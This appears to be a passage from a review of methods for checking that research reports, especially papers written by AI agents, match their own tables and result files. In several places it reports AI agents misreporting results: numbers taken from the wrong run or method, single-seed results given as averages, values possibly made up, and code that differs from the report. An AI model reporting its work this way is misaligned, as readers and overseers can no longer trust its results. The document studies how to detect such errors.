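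Reported scores are often averages over several test sets. A checker then has to look for two whole numbers per set that together reproduce every reported average. Trying all the combinations quickly becomes impractical, so the paper uses integer linear programming, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints.

If no combination fits, the report must have an error in a score, the size of the test set or the description of the averaging. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that the report is correct, because a wrong number can easily fit some combination too.

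### Reading the tables

*Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) describes a program that checks the tables that statcheck skips. Results tables often contain codes explained in a footnote, such as two asterisks for p < .01. The program replaces these codes with their meanings, rewrites each row as text, extracts the test results and recomputes the p-values where it can. By default, it flags a p-value that differs from the recomputed one by more than .02 or falls on the other side of the significance level.

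Regression tables often give only a coefficient and its standard error. The program can divide the coefficient by the standard error to get an approximate z-value, which is reasonable for large samples. In Böschen's worked example, a coefficient of −0.18 has a standard error of 0.1 and two asterisks. The z-value is −1.8 and p is about .07, so the coefficient shouldn't have two asterisks.

The program flags a second error in that table, but for the wrong reason. Its output lists a standard error of 0.6 for a coefficient of 0.12, which gives a p-value of .84 instead of the reported .075. The printed table has a standard error of .06, which gives a p-value of about .046. The reported value would still be wrong, and the error would be more serious because .046 and .075 fall on opposite sides of .05. The output also has a row called "Gender" where the table has "Age", so Böschen may have produced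 the output from another version of the example file. If so, this is another case of results changing without the text around them being updated.

Böschen demonstrates the program on examples but doesn't report how many errors it misses or how many false alarms it raises. It works best on well-structured web pages. In PDF files it can't find captions or footnotes, so it can't tell what the asterisks mean. It also can't read LaTeX source, the format many machine-learning papers are written in.

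### Turning "outperforms" into an inequality

To check a verbal conclusion, a program first has to find the cells it refers to. For "A outperforms B", these are the scores of A and B on the same metric and the same data. It can then compute

$$d = s\,(x_A - x_B)$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two scores, and $s$ is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better. A positive $d$ supports the claim and a negative $d$ contradicts it. If one of the cells is missing, the claim is undecided. The same goes for two equal printed scores, because rounding may hide a difference.

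In the invented table from the first section, $s$ is +1 and $d$ is 0.731 − 0.742 = −0.011, so the table contradicts the claim that the new method is better. If the column had contained error rates, the same numbers would have supported the claim. A program that mistakes the direction of a metric will therefore reverse its verdict. Broader claims involve more inequalities. "A outperforms B on all five datasets" requires all five inequalities to hold, while "on most datasets" requires only three.

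Most research on this task leaves all these steps to a language model. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) defines the task as labeling a claim "support" or "refute" based on a table's caption and cells. There is no label for undecided claims, so a model has to choose one of the two even when the table lacks the relevant cell.

### How well models check a claim against a table

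The best-known early benchmark, TabFact (2020), paired statements with tables from Wikipedia. SciTab (2023) did the same with tables from scientific papers. In many such benchmarks, the builders created false claims by editing true ones, for example by reversing their meaning. A model can sometimes spot an edited claim from its wording without reading the table.

The newest results come from a competition that avoids this weakness. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of sentences from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Annotators edited the table or figure behind each sentence, for example by changing a cell or swapping two row names, and left the sentence unchanged. Most sentences therefore come with one version of the evidence that supports them and one that doesn't. The annotators set aside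 sentences with subjective terms such as "large margin".

The main measure is pair accuracy, which gives credit only if a system judges both versions correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The two best of the 14 teams reached 98.1% by comparing the two versions with each other. Because exactly one version supports the claim, a system that compares them only has to pick the better fit. The best team that judged each version separately scored 73.8%. One of the top teams also tested single models this way on the development data, where Claude Fable 5 scored 74.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70.2%. The other top team's system still scored 82.7% without the comparison, down from 94.3%.

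A reader of a finished report can't compare versions of a table, because the report contains only the latest one. The comparison would help when an agent has updated a table but not the sentence about it, since the old table supports the sentence and the new one doesn't.

The system that scored 73.8% checked some conditions by running Python code. Another team used executable logic queries and came last with 26.9%, so formal checking helps only if the system translates the sentence correctly. Supplying tables as structured data instead of images brought no clear gain, though few teams tried it.

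An earlier paper on the dataset, *SciClaimEval* (2026), gives separate scores for tables with altered cell values, the kind of error most like a wrong number in a report. o4-mini judged both versions correctly in 68.3% of 126 test pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 50.8%.

Pair accuracy makes the task look harder than single-verdict accuracy does, because both verdicts in a pair must be right. The system with 73.8% pair accuracy got 86.5% of its single verdicts right. If its errors were independent, its pair accuracy would be about 75% (0.865²). An accuracy of 86.5% is still too low for checking every sentence of a report, because most flags would be false when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false and the system erred equally often on true and false ones, only about one flag in nine would be right.

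Ho and colleagues add that people can spot most of these mismatches fairly easily, and that nobody knows how common they are in real papers. The competition measures whether a model can judge a claim against evidence that someone has already chosen.

### Counting contradictions in a whole report

The opposite approach is to give a model the whole report and ask for every contradiction in it. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a benchmark in which nine systems research 100 questions and write illustrated reports. The judge, GPT-5.2, looks for statements that can't all be true and that the report doesn't reconcile.

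The judge's instructions explicitly list conclusions that state the opposite of the report's own results as a kind of logical contradiction. For example, the results might show that something is unlikely to succeed while the conclusion calls success almost certain. Such a reversal counts as one contradiction however often the report repeats it. A quantity with two conflicting values also counts as one. The judge ignores citation problems, inconsistent terminology and whether a statement is true in the outside world.

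A fixed scale turns the count into a score. A report with no contradictions gets 10, one or two give 9, three or four give 8, and so on down to 1 for 18 or more. The average scores, multiplied by ten, ranged from 92.4 for Manus-1.6 to 76.2 for the researchers' own system running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages correspond to roughly one contradiction per report for Manus-1.6 and four for the researchers' system.

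Ma and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent. The score doesn't adjust for length, so a system that makes more claims has more chances to lose points.

The score has two larger problems as an estimate of how often conclusions reverse results. It counts reversed conclusions together with every other kind of contradiction, so they have no separate rate. The researchers also compared only their combined text score with human ratings, not the contradiction count on its own. They prompted the judge to be "as strict as possible", which may well produce false alarms, and the judge could also have missed contradictions. The next study measured misses, using errors that human reviewers had already found.

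### Finding a conflict without a hint

*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collects 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers pointed out between the text, figures, tables and equations of 353 scientific papers. Models scored between 27.8% and 53.9% when asked to identify an inconsistency, choose a correction or match the two conflicting parts. The questions were multiple-choice and stated that an inconsistency existed, which a reader of a new report doesn't know.

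*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without that help on 31 papers from the collection, each with a known conflict between the text and a figure or table. In one paper, the caption lists text as the input to the third of three setups, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. The models received the complete papers with a neutral request for a review and wrote 1,445 reviews. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4 graded whether each review had found the known conflict. GPT-5.4 was also one of the six reviewers, but the graders didn't see which model had written a review.

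The flawed figure came up in 60.6% of reviews, but the graders accepted only 3.3% of all reviews as diagnosing the conflict. Reviews mentioned a neighbouring figure without a known flaw almost as often, so a mention isn't a sign of suspicion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews. The graders accepted fewer than 1% of the reviews by the other five models.

Even 3.3% is probably too high. Two of the researchers audited 100 reviews without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them. Both confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted reviews on which they could reach a decision. The grading was clearly lenient, but neither the sample nor its design allows a precise correction. None of the reviews that the graders had rejected was confirmed by both auditors.

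In a separate run, the researchers varied what they told the models, with 186 reviews for each version of the request.

| What the model received | Reviews raising a concern about the flawed figure | Reviews accepted as diagnosing the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| The paper and an instruction to check for contradictions | 23.1% | 7.0% |
| The paper and the name of the flawed figure | 82.3% | 20.4% |
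| The paper, the name and the instruction | 88.7% | 17.2% |

Naming the figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it, raised the diagnosis rate almost fivefold. The instruction to check for contradictions made no reliable difference, whether or not the figure was named. This is evidence against the easiest remedy, which is to add "check that the text matches the figures" to a prompt.

Naming the figure also made the models far more critical, but most of their criticisms did not identify the known conflict. Every named figure was flawed, so the experiment can't show how often a model would object to a sound one. No human audited this run either, so comparing the rows assumes that the graders were about equally lenient in each.

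Once the models had the name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 45.2% of the conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed 35.5%, and GPT-5 nano diagnosed none. None of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, so current models may do better.

In 20 of the papers, the only evidence of the conflict was visual, such as the height of a bar or the path of an arrow in a figure. Models that received only the text diagnosed the conflict in none of 120 reviews. When given the page images and the name of the figure, they diagnosed it in 15.8% of reviews.

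### Choosing what to compare

A user with a new report doesn't know which figure is flawed, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could choose what to check. The model ranked the figures and tables by how central they were to the paper's claims, then checked the top three. The diagnosis rate was 4.8%, about the same as with no help. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs, which is unsurprising because a figure's importance to a paper doesn't show whether it is wrong.

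Poor selection was only part of the problem. In the 64 runs where the shortlist included the flawed figure, the model diagnosed the conflict in 6.3%. When the prompt named only that figure and asked for a consistency check, the rate for the same papers and models was 20.3%. Checking three figures may have reduced the effort the model put into each one, but this comparison was unplanned and the numbers are small.

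Choosing what to compare is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the models failed to diagnose about four in five conflicts even when they were told where to look. The competition results suggest that claims about tables may be easier to check, but the systems in the competition received one claim and one piece of evidence at a time.

A checker could avoid the choice by examining every sentence that discusses a table, comparing each one with its table in a separate step. To find these sentences, it could use the same method that found candidate claims for the competition dataset, where a simple program looks for phrases such as "Table 1" and takes the sentences around them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test separate checks of this kind, which would produce many false alarms. For simple comparisons between cells, the checker could use the inequality above to resolve many of those flags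 with almost no computation, provided the program had found the right cells.

### Errors that leave no mark in the report

Even a perfect report-only checker often could not identify which side of a mismatch is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues point out that, without the raw data, an inconsistent result could mean a mistake in the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value. Similarly, a sentence that contradicts its table may be correct if the agent updated the text but not the table.

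A report can be internally consistent and still be wrong. If an agent takes a score from the wrong run and uses it in the table, the abstract and the conclusion, all three will match. The score will pass GRIM as long as it is a possible value, and the inequality will hold. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that tests of internal consistency can't show whether a number came from the run it describes. Readers of ordinary papers can't check this because they never receive the output of the runs, but an agent's result files make it possible to match each number to its source.

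Several of the errors described earlier can't be detected from the report alone, including the misreported number of training epochs, the four experiments that never started and the physics explanation that agreed with every figure the agents had computed. It isn't clear how common such errors are, because the audit of 135 papers doesn't separate contradictions visible in the paper from those that can be found only by checking the files.

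## Tests of checks that trace each number to the agent's files

Readers who have an agent's files can catch faults that don't show in the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how much the files help by having Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of fault in AI-run research projects, such as test data leaking into training or an agent reporting only its best runs. Half the projects in each test set had the fault. The model was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the projects without the fault.

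Tracing a reported number to the run that produced it is a narrower task and doesn't need a language model. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) outlined such a check, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues say nobody had built one before they did. They tested theirs on the 135 AI-written papers in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark.

### How the checker works

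The program takes a paper's LaTeX source and the agent's working directory, and goes through six steps:

1. It extracts every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with its context. In prose, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. In a table, it is the row label, the column header and the caption.
2. It indexes every number in the result files. Each entry keeps the words that describe it, such as the column header or the chain of keys leading to the value. Code, notes and drafts don't count, because a number in them doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
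3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number.
4. It scores how well the words around the reported number match the words that describe each entry.
5. It repeats the search with decoys, which are copies of the claim with a slightly different number.
6. It gives one of three verdicts: certified, unattributed or untraced.

In step 3, an entry with value $u$ matches a reported number $v$ with $d$ decimal places if

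$$|u - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}$$

For percentages, the program also tries multiplying each entry by 100, so 0.0804 matches "8.04%". It excludes matches in bulk data, such as arrays of more than 20 numbers, because a summary figure is rarely copied directly from raw data.

For step 4, let $C$ be the set of content words around the reported number and $E$ the set that describes the entry. The score is

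$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long descriptions, which would overlap with almost anything. If a sentence has nine content words and an entry has five, one shared word gives a score of 0.09 and two give 0.19. The program requires at least 0.12, so two shared words are enough. In a sentence with 16 content words, two shared words give only 0.11, which is too low.

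The decoys in step 5 differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.4583 they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program gives each decoy the same context and looks for its best-scoring match. It then computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{1 + 10}$$

and requires $p$ to be at most 0.1. Even one decoy that ties with the real number gives 2/11, or 0.18, so the real number has to beat all ten.

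A number is certified if it passes both tests, and unattributed if it has a match but fails either test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say "untraced" means that a value occurs in no result file, but under their formula, values that occur only in bulk data are also untraced.

### Two numbers from the test sample

One paper reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the agent's files round to that value. The better match, with the key "half_chain_entropy_bits" and the value 0.87487, scores 0.38 because the sentence also mentions the half-chain entropy. No decoy scores as high, so the program certifies the number.

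Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result of an encoder, a component that compresses sensor readings. That value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a training configuration setting that scores 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the program leaves the number unattributed. Human annotators agreed that the value came from the wrong source.

### Misattributed and missing values

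To test the checker, Alfaqeeh and colleagues drew 18 papers and labelled 256 numbers from 17 of them. The other paper had no numbers to extract. The annotators saw each number in context with the three best-matching entries, but not the program's verdict. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Among the other 211 numbers, 158 were traceable, 47 came from the wrong source, and the annotators couldn't find 6.

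Among the 53 unsupported numbers, 89% existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many certified numbers, and correcting for that lowers the estimate to 81%. In one case, a fidelity of 0.9992 reported for the proposed method belonged to the baseline. In others, an agent reported the result of a single seed as the average over several. Some of the six numbers missing from the files came from earlier literature, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing, without saving them.

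Both annotators were on the research team. They agreed on 93.8% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa was 0.75 before a consistency review, in which the first annotator changed four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source", so the count of 158 traceable numbers may be slightly too high.

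Searching the files for a value is a poor check. It accepted 87% of the numbers labeled unsupported in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. It also accepted 88% of a separate set of decoys, which were wrong by construction. Agents write thousands of numbers to their files, and many are similar, so almost any plausible value will turn up somewhere.

The 88% chance match rate also weakens the conclusion that most unsupported numbers are misattributed rather than invented. If an agent made up a plausible result, it would probably match some unrelated entry, and an annotator would label it "wrong source". Even a sample consisting entirely of invented numbers could therefore produce a split close to 47 and 6. The kinds of matches are better evidence than the count. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that only a few matches were unrelated lines, such as timers, while others were closely related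 to the claimed quantity, such as the same metric for another method. They don't report how many of the 47 were of each kind, so the share of real misattribution remains uncertain.

### What the checker certifies and what it misses

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84–97%). It was right on 27 of 29 results from eight papers drawn after the researchers froze its rules.

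The next table adds the parts of the checker one at a time.

| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Ignore bulk data | 158 | 48 | 72% |
| Also require matching words | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Also require beating the decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |

Most of the protection against misattribution comes from matching words. The decoy test helps mainly against invented numbers. If an agent did invent a number, the word score alone would let it through about one time in five, and the full check about one time in 75 (last column). Measured against the human labels, the decoy test removes only one more unsupported number, and it also removes 17 traceable ones.

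This precision comes with low recall. After correction for the sampling, the checker finds only about a third of the traceable numbers in a paper. Of the 126 results it didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so reading "not certified" as "wrong" would be a mistake more often than not.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the misses. In 13 cases, the program found the right entry, but its score fell just short, typically because the sentence described several numbers, which diluted its overlap with the entry. In 18, a different entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague key. In the other six, the decoys matched equally well because the files held dense grids of similar results. Agents could prevent many of these misses by giving their results descriptive names.

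### Giving the same evidence to a language model

A language model might recognise that two differently worded descriptions mean the same thing. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same labelling guide, context and three best-matching entries that the annotators had seen. They also tried replacing the checker's word score with a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning. The table covers 129 results they had not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable.

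| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable numbers found (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and Claude agree | 52 | 51 | 1 |

Embeddings did badly because a key's meaning often depends on its exact characters. The keys for a mean and a standard deviation may differ by a few letters, and a general-purpose embedding can give them very similar vectors.

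Claude found 97% of the traceable numbers but was weak at catching misattributed ones. In the full set of 211, it accepted 19 of the 47 numbers attributed to the wrong source, while the checker accepted 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. Claude presumably accepts misattributed numbers because the right value appears beside a roughly suitable description.

The checker and Claude make different mistakes, so they work well together. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. Requiring Claude's agreement removed five of the checker's six wrong certifications and none of its correct ones. Of the numbers the checker hadn't certified, 80% of those Claude accepted were traceable. That is accurate enough to help sort these numbers, but not to decide whether each one is traceable.

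Claude's rejections are more useful for finding errors than the checker's list of uncertified numbers. Claude rejected 27 of the 129 numbers, and 24 of those were unsupported, so it caught 69% of the errors with a precision of 89%. The checker left 72 numbers uncertified, but only 29 of those were unsupported, a precision of 40%. Both precisions would change somewhat in whole papers, which have a smaller share of certified numbers than this sample. Claude also depended on the checker to select its evidence, and a model can't find the right entry if it isn't among the three candidates.

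### Differences between agents, and the case of Claude Opus 5.5

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on the whole benchmark. It produced results for 99 of the 135 papers, and most of the others had too much data to process. The table compares the share of each agent's numbers that the checker certified with how often the benchmark's judge failed that agent on questions about tracing numbers.

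| Agent | Numbers certified | Number-tracing questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7.8% | 55.6% |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead, although the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from only four papers with 113 numbers. In the labelled sample, the checker certified 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents'. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude from this that the OpenAI agents lead because more of their numbers are traceable, not because their files are easier for the checker to read.

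The sample can't support that comparison. About 40% of the numbers drawn for labelling were certified ones, regardless of the share the program had certified in the paper, and this brings the two percentages closer together. Across the whole benchmark, the program certifies 62.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers. If about 92% of those certifications are correct, it must find at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers. That is well above the overall estimate of a third, so the program probably does read some agents' files more successfully than others.

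Claude Opus 5.5 is the one agent on which the judge and the checker clearly disagree. The judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 13.8% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looks at a few headline figures per paper, which Claude Opus 5.5 reports correctly, and that many of its other numbers are hard to trace. This explanation is plausible because there are only about 2.4 number-tracing questions per paper.

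The checker may also be unusually bad at reading this agent's papers. When the researchers read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, and that the agent had computed others while writing and never saved them. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Labelling a random sample of this agent's numbers would show which explanation is right.

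### Comparing claims with the code, then rerunning it

A number can come from the right file even if the code that produced it didn't do what the paper describes. ReAgent, an auditing system by Shen and colleagues, checks for this by reading the code and then running it.

It begins by turning each claim into a "claim contract", a record of the method, dataset, metric, settings and reported result. A language model then looks for the code that implements each part of the contract, and notes anything missing or different. For claims about results, it also writes instructions for a test. One agent plans the rerun and another carries it out. They may fix file paths and software settings but not the method. Each rerun ends in one of four outcomes:

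- Matched: the run supports the reported result.
- Mismatched: the run contradicts it.
- Blocked: something necessary, such as a model file, is missing or unusable.
- Not Reproduced: the system couldn't reproduce the result.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They could audit only 96 of its 188 repositories, because 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model, 10 lacked code and 3 lacked a report. Three of the researchers established the right answers by checking possible problems that Claude models had proposed and inspecting the repositories where the models had found none. They found 28 repositories whose code was inconsistent with the report.

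ReAgent was compared with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with a static audit adapted from *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. All three used GPT-5.4.

| Measure | Static audit | Codex | ReAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether the code fits the report | 31.3% | 41.7% | 78.1% |
| Inconsistent repositories found | 100% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Completed a rerun | Not applicable | 60.4% | 76.0% |
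| Correct on whether the result reproduces | Not applicable | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Correct on both | Not applicable | 35.4% | 70.8% |

ReAgent is the best of the three, but the comparison makes it look better than it is. Since 68 of the 96 repositories were consistent, a program that approved everything would score 70.8% on the first row, well above both of the other methods. The static audit found every inconsistent repository only because it flagged 94 of the 96. Based on the published rates, ReAgent flagged 39 repositories, of which 23 were inconsistent and 16 were false alarms, and it missed five inconsistent ones.

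The 90.6% accuracy on reruns measures how well ReAgent recognises a result that reproduces. Shen and colleagues counted only "Matched" as a positive result and grouped the other three outcomes together, so the score doesn't measure how well ReAgent separates a false result from a rerun that failed because a file was missing.

Reading the code and running it catch different faults. By reading the code, ReAgent caught seven of the eight repositories mentioned earlier, whose scores were reproducible but whose code didn't match the report. For one repository, the report credited an improvement in estimating treatment effects to a technique based on each person's estimated probability of treatment, but the code used a different one. In another case, Codex took a shortcut to save computation and wrongly concluded that an improvement was unverifiable, while ReAgent ran the full official evaluation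 and obtained the reported score of 99.42.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) used reruns in *ScientistOne* to compare five research systems, including their own. They ran each paper's submitted code through the benchmark's official scoring program and checked whether the result matched the score in the paper, allowing for random variation. For one system, only 42% of the papers passed. Because the tasks came with a fixed scoring program, this method avoids much of the trouble ReAgent had with missing files.

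### Independent re-analysis of the same data

A rerun uses the agent's own code, while an independent re-analysis starts again from the data and the question, with new code and possibly a different method. The re-analysis tests whether the conclusion holds up, not whether the report is consistent with its own results.

Two accurate reports on one dataset can reach opposite conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* includes 4,946 analyses by AI agents. A second model read the full record of each, partly to check that the reported quantities matched the computed ones, and passed 3,303 (67%). The rest failed for reasons including invented outputs and poor methods, so the failure rate doesn't measure misreporting alone. Even among the analyses that passed, some found a positive effect and others a negative one, because the agents had made different defensible choices about variables and statistical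 models.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, show how far a conclusion can depend on analytic choices even when the reported numbers are correct. Their agents reproduced the original estimate in each of ten studies from a management journal, then re-estimated it using alternative choices that a separate agent had rated valid. The share of alternatives that kept both the direction of the effect and its significance at the 5% level ranged from 0%, in two of the studies, to 78%. A checker that compared those two papers with their own results could still pass every number.

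In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), the pair also applied the approach to 324 finance papers. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 25% of the defensible alternatives kept the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. The agents had to rebuild the data for nearly all the papers, sometimes from other sources, which may partly explain the low figures. Gao and Xiao also caution that a real effect can lose significance when an alternative adds noise, so a low share doesn't show that a paper is wrong.

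Results were more reassuring in medical research. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) took 20 published papers based on a US cancer registry and had two agents each write an independent report on every paper's research question. Of the 40 reports, 39 were comparable with the original paper, and an LLM judge found that none contradicted its central conclusion.

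Liu and colleagues then looked for analysis choices that might overturn a finding. An agent first tried to reproduce the papers. Of 2,190 separate claims, 77.4% came out within 5% of the published value or, if stated in words, agreed with the published claim. Most failures came from missing or revised data, and only 11% came from the agent's mistakes. Several agents then varied the analysis behind 579 fully reproduced findings, and an LLM flagged 55 of them as seriously affected by at least one alternative analysis. One of the researchers, a medical expert, examined ten of the high-scoring cases. Nine didn't hold up, and one needs further review.

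A re-analysis that disagrees with a report may itself be wrong. In one rejected case, an agent had changed how it selected bone cancers, which added 3,974 records and made survival appear to improve. The added records changed the group of patients under study, and the expert judged the original selection more defensible.

A re-analysis can also agree with an agent's conclusion but miss a misreported number. For example, an agent could misquote its accuracy by a few points, and the re-analysis would still confirm that its method beats the baseline. Finding the error would require comparing the reported number with the agent's own files.

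### Conclusions that contain no number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker can't check a sentence such as "The new method improves accuracy," because it contains no numbers to look up. Given the invented table from the start, it could certify both 0.742 and 0.731 in a sentence that reverses them. It also skips whole numbers, so it would miss the misreported number of training epochs described earlier. It may also fail on a claimed gain of 4.2 percentage points if the agent saved the two scores but not their difference.

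Other number checks have the same limit. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that compares the values in its tables with its measured results and deletes any it can't verify. The paper states that this check doesn't guarantee that the prose is accurate.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, a program that does test verbal conclusions. It compares table entries much like the inequality for "outperforms", but it first needs a formal version of each claim that lists the cases the claim covers. ARATest marks a claim about every case as violated if any case fails, and as inconclusive if no case fails but some can't be decided.

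Fixing in advance which cases a claim covers can change the verdict. One paper claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than its ordinary test accuracy does, on four named datasets. The paper's table supports this for all four. On one of them, the correlation is 0.956 for LCA distance and 0.522 for ordinary accuracy. On a fifth dataset, ordinary accuracy is the better predictor (0.980 against 0.582), but the claim still holds because it explicitly excludes that dataset. Without the stated exclusion, ARATest would have reported overclaiming.

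He and colleagues tried the program on 243 claims from 33 papers that software had already converted into a structured format. They could turn only 54 of the claims into complete tests. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive. Two of the violations were real errors in published papers, where a sentence gave numbers that contradicted the paper's own table. Both papers' authors confirmed the errors. Four other violations came from mistakes in the conversion.

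They also planted 553 errors in tables. ARATest caught all of them, while an LLM judge with the same evidence caught 342 and one with a calculator caught 319. ARATest raised no false alarms on 19 correct controls, but with so few controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%.

The perfect score shows that the comparison is reliable once a claim is in formal terms, but putting it in those terms is harder. He and colleagues designed the program's claim types around these same 243 claims, and it still couldn't test 189 of them. Most of those need another kind of verification.

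## Systems that tie claims to results as the report is written

An agent can record the source of each number as it writes, so a checker doesn't have to work out from the finished report which result each sentence refers to. Some systems use this record to insert numbers directly from the result files, some store a link from each claim to its source, and some reject a sentence until it passes a check. Many combine these methods.

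### Numbers inserted by reference

Tools that insert numbers automatically existed before research agents. With knitr and Quarto, for example, an author writes text and code in one document, and the tool prints the code's result wherever the author has left a placeholder. In the invented example from the first section, the agent would put the same placeholder in the table and in the sentence about the new method's accuracy. The software would print 0.731 in both places and update both after a rerun. Some agents already use LaTeX macros to insert computed values, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose checker traces numbers in finished papers.

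This prevents typing mistakes and outdated values, but an agent can still choose a placeholder for the wrong run, or type a number instead of using one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes checking typed numbers in the program that displays the text. The model attaches a structured claim to each number, and the program compares the number with the claim under a stated rule, such as exact equality or correct rounding. Only numbers that pass are marked "verified", so a number without a claim stays unmarked.

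### data-to-paper, an early example

Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe data-to-paper, a system that takes a dataset and produces a paper in 17 steps. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It links numbers to the data as follows:

1. The program runs the agent's analysis code and records which lines wrote each output file.
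2. It gives every number in the outputs a unique label before showing them to the writing agent.
3. The agent has to wrap each number in the Results section in a hyperlink to its label. If it needs a derived value, such as an odds ratio, it writes a formula using labelled numbers, and the program does the calculation.
4. The program checks that every number has a link with the right label, and sends any errors back to the agent.
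5. In the finished paper, a reader can click from a number to its formula, then to the table, the output file and the line of code.

If a value is missing, the agent has to write "[unknown]" instead of making up a number, and the program then stops the whole run.

Ifargan and colleagues checked the papers by hand. The table covers runs without human help.

| Task | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
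| Choose and test a hypothesis about health survey data or Twitter interactions in the US Congress | 10 | 2 had fundamental errors |
| Repeat a study of a policy change in newborn care | 10 | All analyses correct, 2 misinterpreted |
| Repeat a study comparing several models for placing breathing tubes in children | 10 | 90% had errors |
| The same study with fewer models | 10 per version | 10–20% had errors |

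On the hardest task, two or three one-sentence comments from a person, mostly about the code, were enough to produce accurate papers in all three runs that included them.

The system wrote the papers in the table before it had the linking feature, so these error rates don't measure how well the links work. The links probably wouldn't have prevented the errors in any of the four flawed papers in the first two rows. In three of them the agent misinterpreted a correct analysis, and in the fourth the analysis was wrong.

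### Checks that run during writing

Later systems added checks on the claims themselves. In ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues' research system, the agent first writes an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in a log. A program confirms that the sources exist and the scores match, and a language model looks for overclaiming and internal contradictions. The agent then writes the prose, and a second check compares the draft with the tagged sources. A draft with a serious unresolved problem can't become the final paper.

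In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98.1%) matched the log line in their tag. Most of the 12 failures were items such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor, not wrong results. But the program accepts any difference of up to 5% of the value, so it would accept an accuracy of 84.8% when the log has 81.8%. It would also accept the invented table if the two methods' scores were swapped.

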